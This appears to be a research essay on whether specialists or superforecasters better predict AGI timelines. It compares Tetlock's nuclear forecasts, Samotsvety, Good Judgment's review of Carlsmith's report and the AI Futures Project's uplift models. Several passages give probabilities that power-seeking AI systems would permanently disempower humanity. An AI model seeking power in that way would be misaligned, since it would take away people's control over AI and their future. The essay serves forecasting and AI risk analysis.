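In the XPT, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, which fits this pattern, although the superforecasters were more accurate on the two questions about climate technology. None of these results suggests that generalists have a large advantage over specialists who are willing to forecast.

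### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The comparison most relevant to AGI covers 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked participants in his project which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they said the topic was an important part of their professional work. In 1988, four of the 13 forecasters were nuclear specialists. In 1997, eleven of the 34 were nuclear specialists and nine were specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists, though nobody had picked them for forecasting skill.

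| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, while the small difference on borders could easily be chance. The nuclear specialists' lead also grew with time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on the study, measures how well each group separated the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists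 fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts for them were between 71% and 75%, compared with 51% to 54% for the generalists. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists for most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, such as 6% compared with 14% for Saudi Arabia.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger, because alarm makes their subject look important. Generalists and specialists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less. This is evidence against the general rule that people who study a technology expect too much of it, although these specialists weren't trying to build the bomb and wouldn't profit from its spread.

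The result is fragile because there were only three countries to predict. The participants also had about a minute for each country, and a superforecaster with a few hours to read might have caught up. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the study can't show that specialists have an advantage on long-range questions in general.

A single rare event could also have changed the ranking. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so over the first 25 years the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. The two groups' estimates of the risk over a century were almost the same, 40% and 42%.

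### When specialist knowledge pays

Specialist knowledge is decisive in chess. A superforecaster who barely knows the rules can't say which move will win, however carefully they reason about probabilities. Research mathematics is similar, since most outsiders wouldn't understand the question. In geopolitics, a careful reader of the news can forecast about as well as a professor. Most subjects fall between these extremes, and results from other fields suggest several reasons why.

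Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear weapons are so technical that even a well-informed reader of the news will misjudge a country's progress. In particular, non-specialists overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Border disputes are easier to follow without training.

The commentary by Tetlock and colleagues describes an argument by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who puts more weight on how regular the causes are. Specialists have an advantage only when the causes follow a pattern that takes study to see. Non-specialists also get the answer right if the causes are very regular, and nobody does if they are very irregular. For example, specialists know which materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a nuclear weapon, but borders change for so many local reasons that an expert on Quebec may have little to offer on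 Ethiopia.

Treisman's account also explains why chess and geopolitics make an imperfect scale. Outsiders can easily forecast a technical subject if it follows a steady trend, but one that depends on accidents may be impossible for anyone to forecast. Predictability also doesn't always fall with time. Treisman's research found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

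Private information can give insiders an advantage even in geopolitics. US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" from early December 2021 and later as "very high". Metaculus users didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February, days before the invasion. The advantage was large but lasted only a couple of months, much like the one a lab gets from knowing about a model it hasn't released.

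Fields also differ in how much an expert's standing depends on being right. A mathematician whose proofs keep failing won't stay respected for long, but a political commentator can keep a newspaper column after getting every election wrong. Outsiders have more reason to defer to experts in fields like mathematics, even when they can't follow the reasoning.

### Where AI progress belongs

Short technical questions about AI are arguably nearer the chess end. Leech and Yagudin argue that forecasters need to understand machine learning to predict scaling laws and newly emerging abilities. They give only a 40% probability to their view that expertise might help significantly in complex fields like this one, and that it would be better to look beyond generalists to machine learning specialists who are keen on forecasting. The XPT's benchmark results have since given them some support. The superforecasters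 who had not heard of Minerva lacked relevant technical knowledge, as a newspaper reader would when judging a nuclear programme.

Some technical questions are hard even for specialists. Researchers did no better than chance at choosing between pairs of research ideas in their own field, so specialists won't necessarily do well on a question just because it is technical. On other questions, such as how fast chip performance will improve next year, a published trend may give outsiders nearly all the information specialists have. Specialists should have the largest advantage when a trend is about to change for a technical reason, or when several published results together imply something that nobody has announced yet.

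Forecasting AGI dates looks more like forecasting geopolitics, because the dates depend on much besides research, and no one has a tested record across all of it. An AI researcher can also have an excellent career without making an accurate forecast about AGI, so the profession doesn't select for that ability.

People who expect AGI soon can reasonably reply that if AGI follows mainly from growth in computing and steady improvement in algorithms, its date could be one of Treisman's long-run regularities, and politics might shift it by only a few years. The superforecasters' errors about compute would then matter a great deal. But machine learning researchers disagree among themselves about whether AGI follows from those trends, which is the main point in dispute.

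The nuclear forecasts are the strongest precedent for trusting specialists on forecasts that span decades. By 1988, several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew what a successful programme required and could check how far Pakistan or Iraq had got. Nobody has built AGI, so AI researchers can measure a lab's compute and its models' scores but can't compare them with what earlier successful projects needed.

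Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing whether a checklist could turn generalists into "instant experts" in regular fields. A checklist for nuclear weapons might cover whether a country has the technical means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think one would be worth the sanctions. A similar list for next year's benchmark scores could include the current record, the recent rate of improvement, the compute going into the next models, and any published methods that developers haven't yet combined. Checking the first item would have alerted the superforecasters to Minerva, and checking the last would have revealed Hypermind's error on MMLU. A checklist for AGI would have to specify which abilities are still missing and what it would take to supply them, and AI researchers don't agree on either.

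## Forecasters with both a track record and knowledge of AI

A few groups of forecasters with good records have also studied AI closely and published forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Comparing them with other superforecasters comes close to a controlled test of how knowledge of AI affects forecasts. If the groups are about equally good at forecasting, and those who know more about AI expect AGI sooner, their knowledge may be the reason.

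### Samotsvety's record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on INFER, a forecasting platform for questions about technology and security. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team finished first in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, compared with −0.062 for the next team (lower is better). It won again in 2021 with −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters". The founders then invited other people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

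Eight of Samotsvety's sixteen listed members are also Good Judgment superforecasters, so the two groups overlap. Twelve members give their Brier scores on Good Judgment Open (lower is better) alongside the median score of other users. The eight superforecasters average about 27% below the median, and so do the other four. The members answered different questions, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that Samotsvety's members forecast about as well as superforecasters.

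The Samotsvety forecasters had less technical knowledge than would be ideal for this comparison. Samotsvety (2022) reports that about five members had some AI expertise. Lifland, for example, had done some undergraduate research on how models cope with adversarial inputs, then worked at Ought, an organisation applying AI to reasoning. Another member was doing a doctorate in machine learning. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had written a report on the dangers of AI, and most members discussed it section by section over several weeks, though some had only skimmed it. Samotsvety's forecasts therefore test the effect of knowing the arguments about powerful AI more than the effect of knowing machine learning.

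### Samotsvety's AGI dates

In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety forecast when AGI would arrive. Their average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). A few months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given 20.5% by 2050. The lowest of the eight Samotsvety forecasts for 2050 was 44%, more than twice as high.

But the two groups forecast different events. The XPT question was about Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. Samotsvety's was about an AI passing an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask it, against a person with better general knowledge than 95% of the population and access to experts. Members were told to follow the spirit of this definition. Samotsvety's standard isn't obviously easier to meet. The group points out that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable.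 The XPT's other AGI question, which required a two-hour Turing test and three further abilities, is somewhat closer to Samotsvety's. The superforecasters' median date for that question was 2060, while the eight Samotsvety members' average date for a 50% chance was 2041.

An earlier set of forecasts allows a better comparison because it used nearly the same definition of AGI as the questionnaire that followed the XPT: AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or a change just as profound. In September 2022, eleven Samotsvety members answered questions from the FTX Foundation, a grant-maker, and gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100. If the yearly chance were constant between those dates, the chance of AGI by 2070 would be about 56%. The XPT's superforecasters put it at 13%.

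ChatGPT's release can't explain this gap, because Samotsvety answered before it came out and the superforecasters answered the questionnaire mostly or entirely afterwards, between November 2022 and February 2023.

The method of combining forecasts can't explain it either. For the September forecasts, Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%, while their simple average is 30%. In January, this method and a simple average gave almost the same results.

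In September, Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, and its January forecasts imply about 50%. The group attributes the change to more time spent on the question, experience with the latest systems, and a shift from general base rates towards thinking through AI progress year by year. The change of definition probably contributed too. Because the forecast moved so much in four months, the exact size of the gap between it and the superforecasters' forecast is uncertain.

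Metaculus users also expected AGI earlier than the superforecasters did. Hadshar reports that when the XPT closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weak definition of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The XPT's four-part definition is harder to meet than the weak one but easier than the strong one, so Metaculus users expected strong AGI about twenty years before superforecasters expected the XPT's less demanding version. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, though, and Lifland gave its AI forecasts little weight. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people making them had done at least as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

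### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report

A more direct test is to compare superforecasters who know AI with superforecasters who don't. Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report allows this comparison because the published forecasts label ten of the 21 reviewers as AI experts and the rest as non-experts. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the review.

The reviewers worked alone at first, in September 2022. Among other things, they estimated the probability that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI with advanced abilities that makes plans and understands how to gain and keep power. The experts' median estimate was 75% and the non-experts' was 60%.

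The difference is in the direction the charge implies, but it is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The experts' answers ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the non-experts' from 5% to 90%. On average, the experts were about 7 percentage points higher, but with so few people, the true difference between the two kinds of superforecaster could plausibly be anything from the experts being 23 points lower to 36 points higher. The labels also don't show how much machine learning the experts knew. Twelve earlier reviewers of the report, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, had a median of 70%, between the two groups of superforecasters.

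After the first round, Good Judgment posted the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. They made their final forecasts in May 2023, and this time they also answered questions about AGI:

| Group | By the end of 2042 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 32% | | 73% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, May 2023 | 12% | 40% | 60% |
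| XPT superforecasters, questionnaire | | 13% | |

The FTX Future Fund started the Good Judgment project before Open Philanthropy took over the funding, so the project's AGI questions may have resembled those that Samotsvety answered.

Almost half of the original reviewers were supposed to know AI, and the final round came after the release of GPT-4. Yet the combined forecast for 2042 was well under half of Samotsvety's. Either those reviewers knew much less about AI than Samotsvety's members, or something other than knowledge of AI explains the difference. The two panels of superforecasters also differed widely, at 40% and 13% by 2070. The later panel had more recent evidence and had spent time on Carlsmith's arguments, but the published AGI forecasts aren't broken down by expertise, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered.

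*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares superforecasters' forecasts with Carlsmith's own. The superforecasters ended up giving APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, compared with his 65%. But if such systems caused serious damage while seeking power, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and Carlsmith gave 40%.

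Carlsmith didn't move his forecast far towards the superforecasters', mainly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their accuracy on long-run questions was unproven. But he acknowledges that much of a forecast depends on how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about in writing and may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, a superforecaster who gives a weak technical rationale could still make a good forecast.

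### The AI Futures Project

Lifland went on to work with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In its best-known work, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because they also gave some probability to much later dates.

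A critic found the choice of 2027 a little disingenuous because Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out. Lifland, posting as elifland, replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started, and that using the most likely year was fine if they were open about it.

The project's model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version chose a METR time horizon that seemed long enough for an automated coder, estimated how much effective compute would produce it, and projected when a developer would have that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two serious weaknesses: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree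 about how much the trend will speed up.

In August 2026 they therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, it assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate.

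Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive around May 2028.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If uplift in August was only 1.2, near the top of what METR's second experiment with programmers measured, the date moves to about May 2029. If Kokotajlo's starting figure is right but the doubling time is 3.6 months, the date is late 2027. Knowledge of AI research should help forecasters choose these inputs, but some of the evidence comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup, and the programmers in METR's first trial had badly overestimated theirs. A constant exaggeration would distort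 estimates of the level of uplift more than estimates of its doubling time, but the exaggeration may also have grown.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, and this made him more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

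The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

The largest change came on November 10. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress in the group, gave this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

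Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A reader could reasonably move only part of the way towards their date.

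These dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Samotsvety's forecasts allowed for wars and other interruptions, and the group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan. These dates are also for automating AI research, which could happen before AI can do every other kind of cognitive work. The difference between 2027 and LEAP's superforecaster median of 2047, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore exaggerates the disagreement about AGI.

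The group has started to build a record that others can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The scenario was therefore too fast for 2025 by a factor of about 1.5 at most, which is small compared with the error in the XPT superforecasters' forecast for the cost of training runs. But the 2025 predictions were for less than a year ahead, and the scenario's writers graded them themselves. By August 2026 they had found a clearer miss, which was that China's government had not merged the country's main AI projects as the scenario described.

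Technical knowledge did not bring Lifland and Kokotajlo to the same date for AGI, though they collaborate closely, use the same model and discuss the same evidence. The gap between their dates stayed about the same until August 2026. Lifland allowed extra time for shortages of training data and for mistakes in the model.

### Arguments about whose forecasts to trust

Some of Samotsvety's members think superforecasters are overrated on AI. In 2022 Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to on the risk of an AI catastrophe. He ranked people with excellent judgement who had spent a lot of time on the question highest, followed by Samotsvety and then superforecasters. He put AI specialists with good judgement who hadn't spent much time on such forecasts fourth, though he was unsure about their place. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers. He thought most researchers had "incoherent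 and poor views" because they don't consider forecasting their job.

In an online discussion of Samotsvety's forecasts, one of its founders said that no superforecaster had done better than the three founders on INFER. He also gave examples of superforecasters' mistakes, such as giving an 84% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine when he had given 55%. Another participant pointed out that anyone can find bad forecasts by looking for them, and that a fair test would choose the questions in advance. A superforecaster in the same discussion agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't seem to try as hard as they could, since they have little incentive to study every question deeply.

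A former Metaculus employee who had talked to many superforecasters and professional forecasters about AI was harsher, saying that they often knew almost none of the arguments that AI might transform the world and showed no interest in discussing them. When a colleague objected that these forecasters might just disagree with the arguments, the former employee replied that people who disagreed would have been able to explain why. These are one person's recollections, but they match what McCluskey saw in the XPT.

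Commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, Good Judgment's Hatch wrote that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts as much as possible. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch also objects to calling every good forecaster a superforecaster. Good Judgment requires at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open before it will consider certifying a candidate. Hatch also holds that the method works because it combines a diverse group of trained people, so a handful of friends with excellent individual scores is not a substitute.

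Hatch wants any contest between AI and superforecasters to use the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. None of the comparisons between Samotsvety and superforecasters meets that standard. They also show only that the two groups' AGI dates differ, not which group's dates are more accurate.

### Did knowledge change the dates?

Samotsvety's AGI dates differ too much from the XPT superforecasters' to be explained by chance. In the questionnaire, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. All eight of Samotsvety's January forecasters gave it at least a 50% chance by 2060. If the eight had been drawn independently and at random from the superforecasters, and both groups had used the same definition of AGI, the chance of this would be 0.26⁸, or about one in 50,000.

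But selection could easily produce the difference. That 26% was about 20 of the 78 superforecasters who answered. A group chosen from these 20 could have had dates much like Samotsvety's without being taught anything about AI.

Samotsvety's members weren't a random sample, because the group recruited some of them through social connections. It says this gave it more people from effective altruism than it would otherwise have had. It also warns that members who already considered AI important may have been more likely to take part in the forecasts. Kokotajlo more clearly believed AGI was near before he worked at the AI Futures Project, since he had already given 2030 as his median date in a review of Carlsmith's report.

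There is some evidence against the social explanation. Lifland calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined:

| | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

These five forecasters' AGI forecasts were close to the whole group's, but their forecast of catastrophe was much lower. A background in effective altruism may affect opinions about AI's danger more than opinions about when AGI will arrive. Five people are too few to be sure, and several of them became more involved in the movement after joining Samotsvety. Lifland also writes that he expected a lot of scepticism when the group discussed Carlsmith's report but found little. That suggests he hadn't picked members for their opinions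 about AI, though without forecasts from before the discussions, nobody can tell whether the report changed their minds.

Overlapping membership makes the groups' agreement less informative. Lifland co-founded Samotsvety, forecasts for the AI Futures Project and reviewed Carlsmith's report, which most of Samotsvety's members then read. An error in that report could have misled all of them. Samotsvety says it has discussed how much its members hear only certain kinds of argument, but this selection could still bias their forecasts.

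A forecasting record on other subjects may not carry over to AGI. Most of Samotsvety's record comes from questions that resolved within a year. Results on AI questions would be more relevant. One reader recognised AI risk specialists near the top of the AI Digest's ranking for 2025, but those questions also covered only a year.

Superforecasters' later revisions give some support to the view that knowledge of AI mattered. By 2026, their probability of AGI by mid-century had roughly doubled, moving towards what Samotsvety had forecast before most of the evidence came in. Samotsvety may have understood the evidence earlier, or it may have been chosen because it forecast early dates for AGI and then been lucky about the direction of events.

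One superforecaster's forecasts show how much can still depend on definitions. New Savanna (2025), a blog, quotes a superforecaster who gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 90% chance that AI would not have transformed the economy by then. The blogger, who is sceptical of terms like AGI, took this to mean something that looks like AGI but has little economic effect. Someone who saw only the second forecast might conclude that this superforecaster didn't understand how fast AI was improving.

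### A randomised trial of AI training

Random assignment would deal with the selection problem. Researchers could recruit superforecasters who know little machine learning and ask them to forecast when AGI will arrive and what next year's benchmark scores will be. A randomly chosen half would then take a course on AI, and the other half would take an equally long course on something unrelated, such as the history of electricity. Afterwards everyone would forecast again, working alone. People who already expected AGI soon would be about equally common in both halves, so any large difference between the halves' new forecasts would probably come from the AI course.

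The benchmark questions would show within a year whether the training improved accuracy, and the AGI questions would show immediately whether it changed the forecasters' AGI dates. If the trained group became more accurate and also expected AGI sooner, the charge against superforecasters would be much stronger. If its AGI dates changed but its benchmark forecasts got no better, the course might only have persuaded people. If its accuracy improved but its AGI dates stayed the same, ignorance of machine learning was probably not the reason for the late dates.

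Courses on compute trends, how training works and Carlsmith's arguments could have quite different effects, so a large trial might test all three. The organisers might use teachers who disagree about when AGI will arrive, because a teacher who expects it soon could pass on that opinion along with the facts. No short course could supply years of research experience or a lab's private results.

The trial would need many more people than any group that has published AGI dates so far. If forecasts varied as much as the first-round answers in Good Judgment's review, detecting a shift of 10 percentage points would take about 160 people in each half. Using each person's first forecast as a baseline could cut that number to about 60, if first and second forecasts were strongly correlated.
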